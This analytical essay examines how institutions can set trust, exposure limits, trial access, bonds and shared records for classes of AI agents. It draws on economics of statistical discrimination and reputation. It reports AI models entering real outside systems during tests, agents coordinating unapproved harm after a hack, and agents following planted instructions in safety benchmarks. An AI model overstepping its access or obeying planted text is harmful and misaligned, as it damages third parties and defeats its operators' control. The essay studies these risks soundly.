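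The studies agree that the model usually matters more than the scaffold, but they disagree about how much more and about which models are safe. In the OpenClaw scaffold, Zhou and colleagues found unsafe rates of 71% for GPT-5.5 and 83% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while Bai and colleagues found 76% for GPT-5.5 and 54% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A refund desk would therefore do better to rely on its own experience with refunds than on a model's score in a public safety test.

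The task-based tests also cover only part of what worries the desk. They mostly measure how agents respond to planted instructions and risky add-ons, so they provide little evidence about whether a model will make up a damage claim without prompting, and none about dishonest users. Every case contained a hazard, so the rates don't show how often real requests go wrong.

As models improve, the scaffold may also come to matter more relative to the model. *V³AST-Bench* found that the choice of scaffold affected safety more for stronger models, because weaker ones often caused harm whatever the scaffold. Developers have already released successors to many of the models in these studies.

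### Families, versions and products

An institution that knows the model family may still not know the version, and versions differ a lot. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini took unsafe actions in 39% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 19%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 53% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 27%. The three Claude models ranged only from 17% to 21%. Across the nine GPT, Gemini and Claude models, about 43% of the variance in these rates lay between versions in the same family. The remaining 57% combines the effects of family and scaffold, because each family ran only in its own developer's scaffold.

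Knowing that an agent runs on "Gemini" is therefore much less useful for predicting how it will behave than knowing that it runs on "Gemini 3.1 Pro". A shop that distrusted the whole family because of the older version would have been too harsh on the newer one.

A product's name covers more than its model version does, because the deployer chooses both the model and the scaffold. If the product keeps the same model, its record includes the effects of the model, the scaffold and the pairing. A new or small product has hardly any record, but its model version can supply a starting estimate, and the shares suggest how long to rely on it. If they resemble those reported by Zhou and colleagues, the estimate will be close and the product's own record will change it little, whereas shares like those reported by Bai and colleagues mean that the record should replace the estimate sooner.

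### Failures that strike together

An institution needs to know not only how often agents in a class fail, but also whether they fail at the same time. Suppose a shop sells a $200 gift card to each of 10,000 agents a day, and on average 1% of the purchases are fraudulent. The shop loses an average of $20,000 a day whether it gets 100 bad purchases every day or none for weeks and then thousands at once, but the steady losses are easier to survive.

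Let σ² be the variance of the loss on one agent and ρ the correlation between the losses on any two. The total loss on *n* agents has *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average loss:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{L}) = \sigma^2\left[\frac{1-\rho}{n} + \rho\right]$$

Adding agents shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. If the agents fail independently, ρ is 0 and the number of bad purchases has a standard deviation of about 10, or $2,000. If ρ is 0.2, the standard deviation is about 445, or $89,000. With that correlation, the 10,000 agents spread the risk only as well as five independent ones would.

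The correlation would be almost exactly this high if no agents failed on 20 days out of 21 and 21% failed on the other day. That could happen if the developer released a flawed update or many agents read the same planted text. The average failure rate would still be 1%, but the 2,100 fraudulent purchases on the bad day would cost $420,000.

The same pattern makes a clean record less reassuring. There is a 61% chance that ten days in a row will pass without a failure. The shop would then have 100,000 clean purchases from the class but still know very little about the bad day. For failures of this kind, the number of different days, updates and attacks the record covers matters more than the number of purchases.

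No study has measured ρ for misconduct by agents in real commerce, and 0.2 is only an illustration. There is good evidence, however, that models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared errors more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

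This measure starts from questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't give the chance that they fail together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for that. If two models have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the probability that both are wrong is:

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each have an error rate of 1% and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about once in 10,000 cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, both will be wrong about once in 480. This correlation matters to a refund desk that uses one AI model to check claims from agents running on another, because both models will accept some of the same false claims.

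Choosing a checker from a different model family gives only limited protection against shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge true and false claims, and read each model's verdict from its internal states. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models still accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another method of reading the verdicts, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

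Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, argue that counting providers or model families does little to predict whether a group of models will fail together. They base this on earlier work, including the study by Kim and colleagues. To test a possible alternative to these counts, they collected answers to open-ended prompts from 38 models by 20 providers and measured how well each pair's answers compressed together, which indicates how similarly the two models put text together. Less similar pairs gave the same wrong answers less often on all ten benchmarks, but the relationship was modest (average correlation −0.22). When panels of five models voted, those chosen for this kind of diversity gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, against 12.7 for panels matched for accuracy.

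The models in these experiments all answered the same questions, and hard questions make many models fail together. Agents in a shop mostly have different jobs, so the correlation between their failures may be close to zero on an ordinary day, but it would rise when something affects many of them at once. Tieman and Markou mention a real case, the 2026 hack of the AI company Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents coordinated harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused.

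### Exposure limits for each class

The rule for deciding whether to trust, check or refuse an agent applies to one request at a time, so it doesn't account for the risk that many agents could fail together. Under this rule, the shop could trust every agent in a class that is 99.9% honest, even though they all run on the same model version. An exposure limit caps the total amount the institution could lose if the whole class failed at once.

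Suppose the gift card shop could survive a loss of $100,000 and thinks up to 21% of a class might fail before anyone noticed. It should have no more than about $476,000, or some 2,380 gift cards, at risk with that class at any time. A purchase counts towards the limit until the shop can be fairly sure it was honest. If the shop finds this out within hours instead of weeks, the same limit allows more sales.

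When a class reaches its limit, the shop can still serve the next agent by delaying delivery or paying for an individual check that would catch the shared fault. Checking the user's identity wouldn't help against a flawed model update, since the users would all be genuine.

Limits burden honest users, mostly those whose agents come from popular families. The three families behind most agent products would reach a fixed limit first even if they were the safest. The shop could respond by spreading its business more evenly, but this may not reduce the risk by much. If the 10,000 agents came equally from three families that failed independently of one another, the standard deviation would fall from 445 bad purchases to 257. If failures were correlated nearly as strongly between families as within them, in the ratio that Gorbett and colleagues found, it would fall only to about 402. The harm from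 adding a family with a worse record for variety could easily outweigh that benefit.

Each limit should cover the group of agents that a particular failure would affect. A faulty update affects agents running that model version, a compromised tool affects the products that use it, and text planted on a popular website could mislead agents from every model family. A large institution therefore needs limits at more than one level, including one for all AI agents together.

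### What one incident says about a family

In 2026 three developers disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Anthropic had told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and the Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

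The more likely a sound model family is to produce an incident, the less a single incident should change an institution's view of the family. As an invented example, suppose a bank thinks there is a 10% chance that a family has a serious flaw. A flawed family would have a 90% chance of producing an incident in testing, and a sound one would have a 30% chance because of some mistake in the test. After one incident, Bayes' rule raises the chance of a flaw from 10% to 25%. If the bank then learns that incidents happen at other developers too, and raises the 30% to 60%, the chance of a flaw peculiar to this family falls to 14%.

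The three developers' disclosures are thus better evidence about AI agents in general than about the differences between Claude, Gemini and Meta's models. They give the bank a reason to be more careful with all agents that can reach sensitive systems, but hardly any reason to switch model families. Comparing the families by number of incidents would also be misleading. Anthropic's four cases shared a misconfiguration, so they are weaker evidence than four unrelated failures. A count also leaves out how many tests each developer ran and how hard it looked for problems afterwards.

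An incident involving one model is better evidence of what kinds of failure to look for in other models from the same family than of how often to expect them. *CritICL* (2026) compared the mistakes of small and large models in the same family. Their most common types of error ranked very similarly, with correlations of 0.91 for Qwen and 0.88 for Llama, but the frequencies changed with size. These were errors on test problems, and it is uncertain whether misconduct follows the same pattern.

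The setting also matters, because the safety tests showed that a model's behavior on one kind of task poorly predicted its behavior on another. A bank whose agents work inside its computer systems should first recheck those running on the affected version, then those on related versions. Meanwhile, it can lower the exposure limit for the model family and raise it again if the checks find nothing. A shop whose refund desk only receives messages from agents has much less reason to change anything, because the incidents involved models doing cybersecurity tasks in what they had been told was a simulation.

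## Can distrust of a class persist when it is mistaken, or make itself true?

An institution that refuses a class of agents stops learning about it, so if the refusal was wrong, the institution never receives the honest requests that would have revealed the mistake. An institution that trusts a bad class by mistake usually finds out, because it loses money.

### How one early fraud can shut out a good class

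Suppose the gift card shop has no way to check requests, so it must refuse any class that is less than about 99% honest. A new deployer's agents are 99.5% honest, which would earn the shop $0.99 per request. The shop even starts with the right estimate, but holds it loosely, giving it only as much weight as 100 purchases. (The numbers are again invented.)

A single fraud among the first 51 purchases would push the estimate below the break-even point, and the shop would stop dealing with the class. The chance of that is 23%, and the chance that the shop ever stops, including after an unlucky run later on, is about 37%. Once it stops, it has no new purchases to count, so the estimate never changes.

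If the class were only 98% honest and the shop started with the same estimate, it would lose about $2 per request. There is a 64% chance that a fraud would lead the shop to stop within 51 purchases. If no fraud occurred in that time, later frauds would eventually correct the estimate.

*Experience-Based Discrimination* (Lepage, 2024) describes the same asymmetry among employers. Employers who have good experiences with a group hire more of its members, which corrects an estimate of the group that was too high, while those who have bad experiences hire fewer and so keep an estimate that was too low. An experimental labour market supported the model's main predictions. Benson and Lepage (2025) found the pattern in the records of a large American retailer. Managers who had bad early experiences hiring Black workers hired substantially fewer of them afterwards, and the decline lasted.

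Pooling records between institutions doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) models unprejudiced firms that share all their data on past hires and choose between candidates from two equally skilled groups. The firms have to learn how to read each group's qualifications, much as a bank must learn what a particular deployer's logs mean. If the early data happen to make the smaller group look worse, even its best candidate tends to lose to someone from the larger group. The firms then don't hire from the smaller group, so they don't gather the data that would correct their estimate.

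The paper measures the damage by regret, the total skill that firms lose compared with always hiring the best candidate. When the groups are equally large, regret over *N* hires grows roughly as √*N*, so the average loss per hire shrinks towards zero. When one group is smaller, expected regret grows in proportion to *N*, so the average loss stays above zero. If the result carries over to AI agents, small deployers and unfamiliar model families are more likely than the three big families to stay underestimated.

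### Beliefs that were wrong from the start

An institution can also refuse a class on hearsay, without ever having dealt with it. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) uses its title phrase to mean unequal treatment that comes from incorrect beliefs about a group. Some of these beliefs are stereotypes, and others come from a lack of information. For example, an employer might know a group's average productivity but not realise that its more productive members are the ones who apply.

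Both kinds of mistake could easily happen with AI agents. A bank might expect agents to fail as often on ordinary requests as they do in safety tests full of traps. Or it might correctly estimate the average for all agents and apply it to those that identify themselves as AI, even though these could be more honest than those that pose as people.

Mistaken beliefs are hard to distinguish from dislike. The usual test compares an employer's decisions with how well each group performs, and any difference in treatment that performance can't explain counts as prejudice. This assumes the employer knows the groups' actual performance. Bohren and colleagues reviewed papers on discrimination in ten economics journals from 1990 to 2018. They found that 62% distinguished taste-based from statistical discrimination, but fewer than 7% included inaccurate beliefs in their analysis.

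Their own experiment shows how misleading the usual test can be. Workers answered a set of questions, then participants acting as employers viewed 20 worker profiles and stated the most they would pay each worker. They offered Americans less than Indians, although both groups had performed equally well. Under the usual test, this would count as prejudice against Americans. But the employers also reported how well they expected each group to do, and they wrongly expected Americans to do much worse. After learning the true averages, they made offers for ten more workers, and these offers shifted in the direction that corrected the mistake.

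An institution could use the same method on its own staff. If the managers of a refund desk insist on refusing agents, the institution can ask them what share of agents' claims they think is false, show them the real figure, and see whether they change their minds. But if everybody refuses a class, there may be no real figure to show.

### Occasional trial access

An institution can get the missing data by deliberately dealing with some members of the class it refuses. Suppose the gift card shop isn't sure whether a class is 99.5% honest, which would earn it an average of $0.99 per request, or 98% honest, which would lose it an average of $2.04. It accepts 500 requests and then admits the class if no more than five were fraudulent. A class that is 99.5% honest passes this trial about 96% of the time, and one that is 98% honest passes about 7% of the time.

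If the class is bad, the trial costs about $1,020. If it is good, the shop earns about $495 during the trial and $9,900 from the next 10,000 requests. Counting only those 10,000 requests, the trial is worthwhile if the shop thinks there is at least a one-in-five chance that the class is good. A shop that refuses every class it considers probably bad therefore gives up money.

The shop should choose the trial requests at random from those it would otherwise refuse, because picking only the most reassuring ones would teach it little about the rest. A refund desk can learn at lower cost by fully investigating a random sample of claims before paying any of them.

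A small shop may still prefer to let others run the trial, since it would bear the losses while its competitors could copy the result. An industry body, or the deployer itself, therefore has reason to cover the losses. Komiyama and Noda propose a subsidy for hiring from groups about which firms know little. In their best version, the subsidy ends once there is enough data, because ordinary differences between candidates lead firms to keep learning without it. Its total cost hardly grows with the number of hires.

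Komiyama and Noda also study the Rooney Rule, which started in American football and requires employers to interview at least one minority candidate for each job. A marketplace that admits ten shopping agents could similarly be required to fully check at least one agent from an unfamiliar deployer. Their verdict on the rule is mixed, because the reserved place can take an interview from a better majority candidate. They find that the rule does less harm if it is temporary.

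### When the gatekeeper is itself an AI agent

If an institution uses an AI agent to judge other agents, that gatekeeper can form and keep mistaken beliefs about classes too.

An early demonstration used small game-playing agents instead of language models. In *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents*, Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained agents to cross a river in two-person boats, which moved quickly only if both rowed properly. Every player was purple or teal and wore a badge that identified it individually. In some training populations, colour predicted who would row properly. The researchers then tested the agents among new players whose colour did not predict how they rowed.

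The researchers scored how far each agent chose partners by colour instead of behaviour. Random choice gave a score between about −10 and 10, while choosing only by colour gave at least 28. Agents without memory that had trained on two races per game averaged 18 in the first race and 21 in the last. Agents with memory that had trained on eight races per game did better, averaging 7 in the first race and 5 in the last. The more strongly colour had predicted behaviour in training, the more an agent relied on it afterwards, and no type of agent reliably learned to ignore it. The mistake persisted even though the agents could see evidence against it by watching how everyone rowed.

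Language models can also start treating identical groups differently. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, asked models to fill 40 jobs with applicants from four made-up groups. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job. After an early success, the models tended to keep giving the same kind of job to the same group, so they got no evidence that the other groups would have done as well. On an index from 0 (each group did all four kinds of job equally often) to 2 (each group did only one kind), random assignment scored 0.25, people scored 0.84 and the leading models of the time averaged 1.39.

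Newer and larger models sorted the groups more strongly than their predecessors. Telling the models to value diversity as well as success helped, but making their outputs more random hardly helped. An institution that uses a model as its gatekeeper should therefore explicitly include trial access in the model's task, because a model told only to avoid losses may never try a class again.

A gatekeeper may also favour agents that share its own label. Lee (2026), in *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents*, ran 360 simulations with six small open-weight models. In each simulation, 20 agents took 500 turns, with actions such as complimenting, cooperating with or criticising one another. Half the agents belonged to a group called Kappa and half to one called Tilon. With all six models, agents favoured their own group when the labels were visible but not when they were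 hidden. The effect was strongest in Qwen3, where the share of compliments was 15 percentage points higher towards an agent's own group than towards the other.

Once the agents could see the labels, they gave fewer compliments and offers of cooperation to the other group and were neutral towards it more often, but they didn't criticise more. An auditor who counted the types of action without checking who received them would miss this. Likewise, a bank could find that its gatekeeper is always polite and approves a normal share of requests, but not notice that it approves fewer from one model family.

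However, an agent in Lee's simulations lost nothing by complimenting another. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, shows that labels alone produce much less favouritism when agents have something to lose. Agents from fifteen OpenAI models divided ten points between a member of their own group and a member of another. When they couldn't keep any points, the label alone produced a median of about 6 points of favouritism in the models that responded to it. When they could keep points for themselves, the figure fell to about 2, and what they had seen others do mattered more. After ten rounds of play, favouritism rose by a further 3.5 to 8 points in eleven of the models, and most models extended it to strangers with the same label.

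The agents seemed to be copying what they had seen. When Chen gave them an invented history in which their group had treated both groups equally, the favouritism nearly vanished, and when their group had favoured the other one, it reversed. Eleven of the models preferred a generous individual from the other group to a stingy one from their own, while the four smallest chose by group membership.

For an institution that uses a strong model as its gatekeeper, these results make a bare class label less worrying and old records more worrying. A gatekeeper that reads years of logs in which the bank refused a certain class may keep refusing that class, including new deployers in it. The bank can test for this by sending the gatekeeper identical requests with different class labels and comparing the decisions.

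### How distrust can make itself true

So far we have assumed that the share of honest agents in a class is fixed, whatever the institution believes. In his work on statistical discrimination, Kenneth Arrow let the group respond to how employers treat it. If employers expect a group to be unskilled and won't give its members skilled jobs, the members have no reason to acquire skills, and the employers' belief becomes true only because they held it.

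Coate and Loury's *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993) turned this idea into a model in which workers decide whether to pay for training. To apply it to AI agents, suppose each deployer in a class decides whether to pay for safety work, such as filters against planted instructions. The cost is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across deployers, and access to the institution is worth 1.6 to each of them. The institution can't see who has done the work, but it has a test that safe agents always pass and unsafe agents pass half the time.

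The institution gains 1 from each safe agent it admits and loses 2 from each unsafe one. So it needs at least two thirds of the agents that pass to be safe. If a share π of the class is safe, the share among agents that pass is:

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\pi)}$$

This equals two thirds when π is one half. The institution therefore admits passing agents only if it believes more than half of the class is safe.

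| | It believes most are safe | It believes few are safe |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Admit agents that pass | Refuse all agents |
| Expected value of access for a safe agent | 1.6 | 0 |
| Expected value of access for an unsafe agent | 0.8 | 0 |
| Gain from safety work | 0.8 | 0 |
| Share of deployers that do the work | 80% | 0% |

Under the first policy, safety work raises a deployer's chance of access from a half to certainty. That increase is worth 0.8, so every deployer whose cost of safety work is below 0.8 does it, and 80% of the class is safe. Under the second policy, safety work brings no benefit, so nobody does it. Each belief leads to a policy that makes it true, even though the deployers are the same in both cases.

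Fang and Moro describe such discrimination as a failure of coordination, because both sides would prefer the other outcome. In the example, when the institution admits agents that pass, it makes 0.6 per applicant and deployers make an average of 1.12 after paying for safety work. Both make nothing when it refuses all agents.

A mistaken belief can become correct. Imagine that 80% of a class is safe, but a widely reported incident convinces institutions that only 40% is. At first they are wrong, and trial access would show it. But if they refuse the class for long enough, deployers stop paying for filters that no longer earn them anything. A trial a year later would then find hardly any safe agents, and the institutions would conclude that they had been right all along.

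Small trials don't solve this version of the problem. If institutions admit a random 10% of the agents that pass, safety work is worth only 0.08, and 8% of the class becomes safe. For more than half of the class to become safe, institutions would need to admit more than 62.5% of the agents that pass. A promise to admit the whole class after a good trial might help, but each deployer would be tempted to leave the safety work to the others.

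A small institution can't change the outcome alone either. A shop that provides 5% of the access a deployer cares about can make only 4% of the class safe. Coate and Loury reach the same conclusion about a single employer among many. A platform that provided more than 62.5% of the access could break the cycle by itself and would have good reason to try.

The example assumes that deployers do safety work only to gain access. In practice, their own customers also want agents that strangers can't hijack. If meeting that demand alone were worth more than 0.5 to each deployer, over half of the class would be safe even when refused access, and distrust could no longer make itself true. The risk of self-confirming distrust is greatest for precautions that protect only the institution, such as checks against false refund claims, because the agent's user has little reason to pay for them.

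The theory also applies better to the scaffold than to the model. A deployer that loses access may cut spending on filters within months, but it can't make the underlying model less honest. The developer could do so by spending less on alignment, but it sells the same model to many other customers.

### Mandates and subsidies

A law could require the institution to admit every agent in the class, whatever its test result. Access would then be worth 1.6 to both safe and unsafe agents, so safety work would again bring no benefit, and none of the agents would be safe. The deployers would have access, but the institution's distrust of the class would be correct.

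Coate and Loury found that a milder rule, which requires the institution to admit a distrusted class at the same rate as a trusted one, can have a similar effect. Suppose 80% of agents in the trusted class are safe and 90% pass the test. None of the agents in the distrusted class are safe at first, so only half pass. To reach a 90% admission rate for that class, the institution admits every agent that passes and 80% of those that fail. An unsafe agent in that class now has a 90% chance of access, so safety work is worth only 0.16.

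As some deployers do the work, more agents pass and the institution needs to admit fewer that fail. But the process settles when only 20% of the class is safe. The institution still correctly regards the class as worse, and would refuse the class again if the law lapsed. Coate and Loury call this a patronizing equilibrium. It requires the trusted class to be much larger, making up more than three quarters of all agents in this example. Otherwise the institution would do better to comply by turning away some trusted-class agents.

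An equal-access rule can also work as intended and bring both classes to 80%. Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008), in *Experimenting with Affirmative Action*, tested the model in a laboratory under some conditions where theory predicted this good outcome and others where it predicted the patronizing one. They easily reproduced most features of the good outcome, but participants' behaviour diverged from the patronizing prediction. This suggests that the theory may exaggerate the danger of equal-access rules. The finding doesn't support mandating access regardless of the test result, because a deployer would then gain nothing from safety work, whatever anyone believes.

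A better rule would require the institution to admit every agent that passes, regardless of class. Safety work would be worth 0.8, and 80% of deployers would do it. The institution would lose 1 per applicant while the class was still unsafe, but would gain 0.6 once deployers had responded, and the rule could then end. Coate and Loury set this option aside because a regulator would have to see everything an employer bases its decision on. A regulator could do this more easily with AI agents if the gate is automated and logs each test result. The institution might still choose a test that the distrusted class tends to fail for irrelevant reasons.

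Coate and Loury generally prefer subsidizing workers who obtain good jobs to subsidizing employers who promote them, since employers may respond by lowering their standards. But when employers refuse the whole group, neither subsidy works. A bonus for deployers that gain access is worthless if none of them expects to gain it. If the institution received less than 2 per agent, the subsidy wouldn't cover its loss on an unsafe one, so it would still refuse. If it received more than 2, it would admit even agents that fail, and safety work would be pointless.

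Paying for the safety work itself would succeed if someone could verify that it was done. With a payment of 0.55, 55% of the class would do the work, enough for the institution to start admitting agents that pass. The payment could then stop, and the share of safe agents would rise to 80%.

### How a bond removes the bad outcome

A bond is money that a deployer deposits in advance and forfeits if its agent misbehaves. Ryoo (1995), in *Statistical Discrimination, Affirmative Action, and Mismatch*, points out that a similar bond, which a worker would forfeit to the firm if he turned out to be unqualified, would eliminate the discriminatory equilibria in Arrow's model and in Coate and Loury's.

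In the example, a bond of 2 is enough if the institution always discovers unsafe agents after admitting them. The bond covers the institution's whole loss, so it can admit agents that pass even if it thinks the entire class is unsafe. The deployer of an unsafe agent would gain 1.6 from access but lose the bond of 2, so it stays away. The deployer of a safe agent still gains 1.6, which is more than the highest cost of safety work. Every deployer therefore does the work, and the belief that few agents are safe can't persist.

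If the institution discovers only a quarter of the unsafe agents, the bond has to be 8. At that size, a 5% chance of wrongly losing the bond would cost a safe agent's deployer 0.4 on average, and a 20% chance would cost 1.6, the full value of access. Small deployers may also lack the cash to post it. Bonds can also signal quality, but here they work mainly by making the institution's belief irrelevant.

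Ryoo's model suggests a further limit. Its workers are uncertain about their own ability, and Ryoo argues that this leaves no room for a better contract. A deployer may be in the same position, since it often can't tell whether the model it has licensed has a hidden flaw. A bond would still compensate the institution for the flaw, but it couldn't keep out flawed agents whose deployers didn't know they were flawed.

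### When both sides must invest

Institutions may have to spend money too. A bank that wants to serve agents might need an interface they can use reliably, a way to confirm what the user authorised, and staff to handle disputes. Deployers can't always tell in advance whether a bank has done this properly.

Craig and Fryer (2017), in *Complementary Bias*, model such a situation in hiring. Workers invest in skills, firms invest in making their workplaces suitable for a group, and each side sees only a noisy signal of what the other has done. Distrust can begin on either side. They imagine that after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 American employers stopped discriminating and held the same beliefs about Black and white applicants. If Black workers still expected hostile workplaces, they would not invest in skills, and employers would learn to distrust them again.

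Suppose the institution in the example is willing to admit agents that pass, but deployers see only a 50% chance that its interface works. Safety work is then worth 0.4 instead of 0.8, so only 40% of the class is safe. Because that is less than half, the institution stops admitting agents that pass. It would have to convince deployers that the chance was above 62.5%, and announcing a friendlier policy might not be enough.

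This is why Craig and Fryer conclude that policies aimed at only one side will be ineffective. They propose investment insurance, in which the government makes its own noisy assessment of workers and firms. It offers to hire workers who seem qualified but whom employers have turned away, and it gives firms a similar assurance that their investments will pay off. In their model, no other policy does better. For AI agents, a card network could compensate deployers whose agents pass a common test but are denied access. It could also compensate institutions that build a sound interface but attract few agents. If both groups believed the promise, the network would seldom have to pay.

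Evidence that two-sided policies work better is limited. Craig and Fryer cite two American job training programmes that combined training for workers with commitments from employers. Participants earned about 30% more than a control group, compared with an average effect of 9.3% in 207 other programmes. Craig and Fryer call this evidence preliminary, and the programmes differed in other ways.

### Deployers can leave the class

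In these theories, people mostly can't leave the group by which employers judge them, but deployers can change the class their agents belong to. If institutions refuse a deployer's agents because they run on a certain model family, the deployer can often switch to another family, which those institutions might accept.

If switching is cheap, self-confirming distrust does deployers little lasting harm. In the example, a deployer in the refused class earns nothing, but in a trusted class it would earn 0.8 on average without doing any safety work, and would earn more by doing the work if its costs were low. If switching costs less than 0.8, every deployer leaves the refused class. Because the newcomers have the same costs as the deployers already in the trusted class, 80% of them do the work, and that class stays as safe as before. The developer of the abandoned model bears most of the loss.

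A high switching cost has a worse effect. Suppose switching costs 0.9. A deployer that does no safety work won't switch, since it would gain only 0.8 by doing so. Deployers whose safety costs are below 0.7 will do the work and switch, because they still gain overall. Those that remain have safety costs between 0.7 and 1. If the institution then gave their class a fair chance and admitted agents that pass, only deployers with safety costs below 0.8 would do the work, a third of the class. The institution would be right to refuse the class again. The two classes began with identical deployers but would now differ, and better coordination could no longer fix this.

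Deployers can also form a new class. Craig and Fryer summarise a 2001 model by Hanming Fang in which people choose their group identity and firms favour one that has no obvious connection with the job. The favoured group has a stronger reason to invest, so firms can benefit from favouring it. Deployers could set up an association whose members' agents carry a common mark. Even if the mark were no evidence of safety, institutions that admitted marked agents when they passed the test would give members the full incentive of 0.8, and 80% of members would do the work.

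## Who has reason to behave well when a whole class shares one reputation?

If institutions admit or refuse a class as a whole, its good name belongs to all its members, and each can damage it at the others' expense. Suppose that 100 deployers of equal size build agents on one company's model, and institutions judge all these agents by their combined record. A good record is worth $100,000 a year to each deployer. Taking care, for example by filtering out planted instructions, costs a deployer $5,000 a year. (The numbers are invented.)

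If access improves in proportion to the share of careful deployers, one deployer's care secures a hundredth of the value of a good record. That deployer gains $1,000, and the other 99 gain $99,000 between them. Since care costs $5,000, the deployer does better to save the money and rely on the others, which economists call free-riding. If all 100 deployers reason this way, they save $500,000 in total but lose a record worth $10 million.

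The developer has much more at stake. If its fees rise by 10% of what the deployers gain, or $10,000 per deployer, a good record brings it $1 million a year. It would pay up to that much for a better model if the record depended on it. This incentive may still be too weak, because the developer would turn down a $2 million improvement worth $11 million to itself and the deployers together unless it could raise its fees further.

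With fewer than 20 equal deployers in the class, each would gain more than $5,000 from its own care. If deployers differ in size, and the cost of care and the value of access both grow with size, care pays for any deployer with more than 5% of the class's traffic. A few large deployers may therefore be careful while many small ones free-ride.

Whether deployers have reason to behave well also depends on how institutions respond. If institutions refused the whole class as soon as one deployer became careless, every deployer would have its full $100,000 at stake and would take care. But a single false alarm would then make every deployer lose that amount.

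### How pooled records affect developers and deployers

In 2014 an undercover report exposed poor hygiene at Burger King restaurants in Cologne. The company blamed the individual outlets, but German customers blamed Burger King. Nocke and Strausz (2022) use this case in *Collective Brand Reputation* to introduce their model. It has one "global" player, such as a franchisor, that is active in every market, and many "local" players, such as outlets, that are each active in one.

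A product is good only if both the global player and the local one make an effort. Buyers can't see effort, only noisy signals of past quality. They see the signals from their own market if brands are separate, but only the total number of good signals across all markets if the brand is shared. The threat that buyers will leave after bad signals makes effort worthwhile, but because the signals are noisy, buyers sometimes leave even when every player has made an effort. The best arrangement keeps all players making an effort while minimizing the risk of this mistake.

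To see the effect of pooling, suppose three deployers use the same model. A careful deployer's agents have a bad month 10% of the time by chance. That rises to 40% if the deployer is careless or the developer neglects the model.

| | Separate records: an institution drops a deployer after one bad month | Shared record: it drops the class if at least two deployers have a bad month |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is careful | 10% | 2.8% |
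| One deployer is careless | 40% for that deployer | 8.2% |
| The developer is careless | 40% for each deployer | 35.2% |

The shared record leads to fewer mistakes when everyone is careful. It also reveals the developer's neglect more clearly, since neglect makes exclusion nearly 13 times as likely, compared with four times under separate records. But a deployer's carelessness makes exclusion only about three times as likely under the shared record, because the other two deployers usually have good months. Nocke and Strausz call the benefit the informativeness effect and the drawback the free-rider effect.

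If only the global player's effort is costly, a shared brand provably does at least as well as separate ones. If only local effort is costly, a shared brand never does better. When both are costly, the result depends on how the players divide the revenue. If each side's share of the revenue equals its share of the costs, sharing a brand is never an improvement, because the local players need a larger share of the revenue to offset the temptation to free-ride.

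With the right division, a shared brand wins if the players care enough about the future, but it can't grow without limit. Someone selling four products should use one brand if the players are very patient, two brands of two products if they are moderately patient, and four brands if they are impatient. As patience becomes almost perfect and brands grow very large, the best average profit per market approaches:

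$$\lambda_G(1-c)+\lambda_L v^I$$

Here *c* is the total cost of effort when the product sells for 1, λ_G and λ_L are the global and local players' shares of that cost, and *v*ᴵ is the profit under separate brands. If effort costs 0.2 and signals are wrong a third of the time, separate brands earn 0.6, but would earn 0.8 if nobody ever left by mistake. If the two sides split the costs equally, a shared brand can earn up to 0.7, because pooling removes the loss from these mistakes on the global side but not on the local side.

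### From franchises to AI agents

We can apply this model to AI agents by treating the developer as the global player, deployers as local players and institutions as buyers. A developer's effort mostly applies to all markets at once, since many deployers use the same model version. Nocke and Strausz show that their results also hold in that case, and that a shared brand then does at least as well as when the global player can neglect individual markets.

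Other parts of the comparison are weaker. The model assumes that a product fails unless both sides make an effort, but a deployer's good filters can partly make up for a developer's weak AI model. It also assumes that the developer earns a share of the deployers' revenue, but a company that gives away open-weight models may earn nothing from them, and a developer that makes most of its money elsewhere might hardly notice losing some refund business. Finally, the model assumes that everyone plans to stay in the market, which isn't true of a fraudster.

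The model also assumes that buyers can't tell the local players apart. When buyers can, they may punish only the player at fault. Nocke and Strausz mention that airlines refused to accept Boeing planes assembled in Charleston after learning of problems at the plant there.

The level at which an institution keeps records therefore decides whose behaviour they discipline:

| Record kept for | Effort it rewards | Who can free-ride on it |
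|---|---|---|
| A model version or family | The developer's training and testing | Careless deployers and dishonest users |
| A deployer | The deployer's filters, tools and checks on users | Dishonest users |
| A user's account | The user's honesty | A thief who takes over the account |

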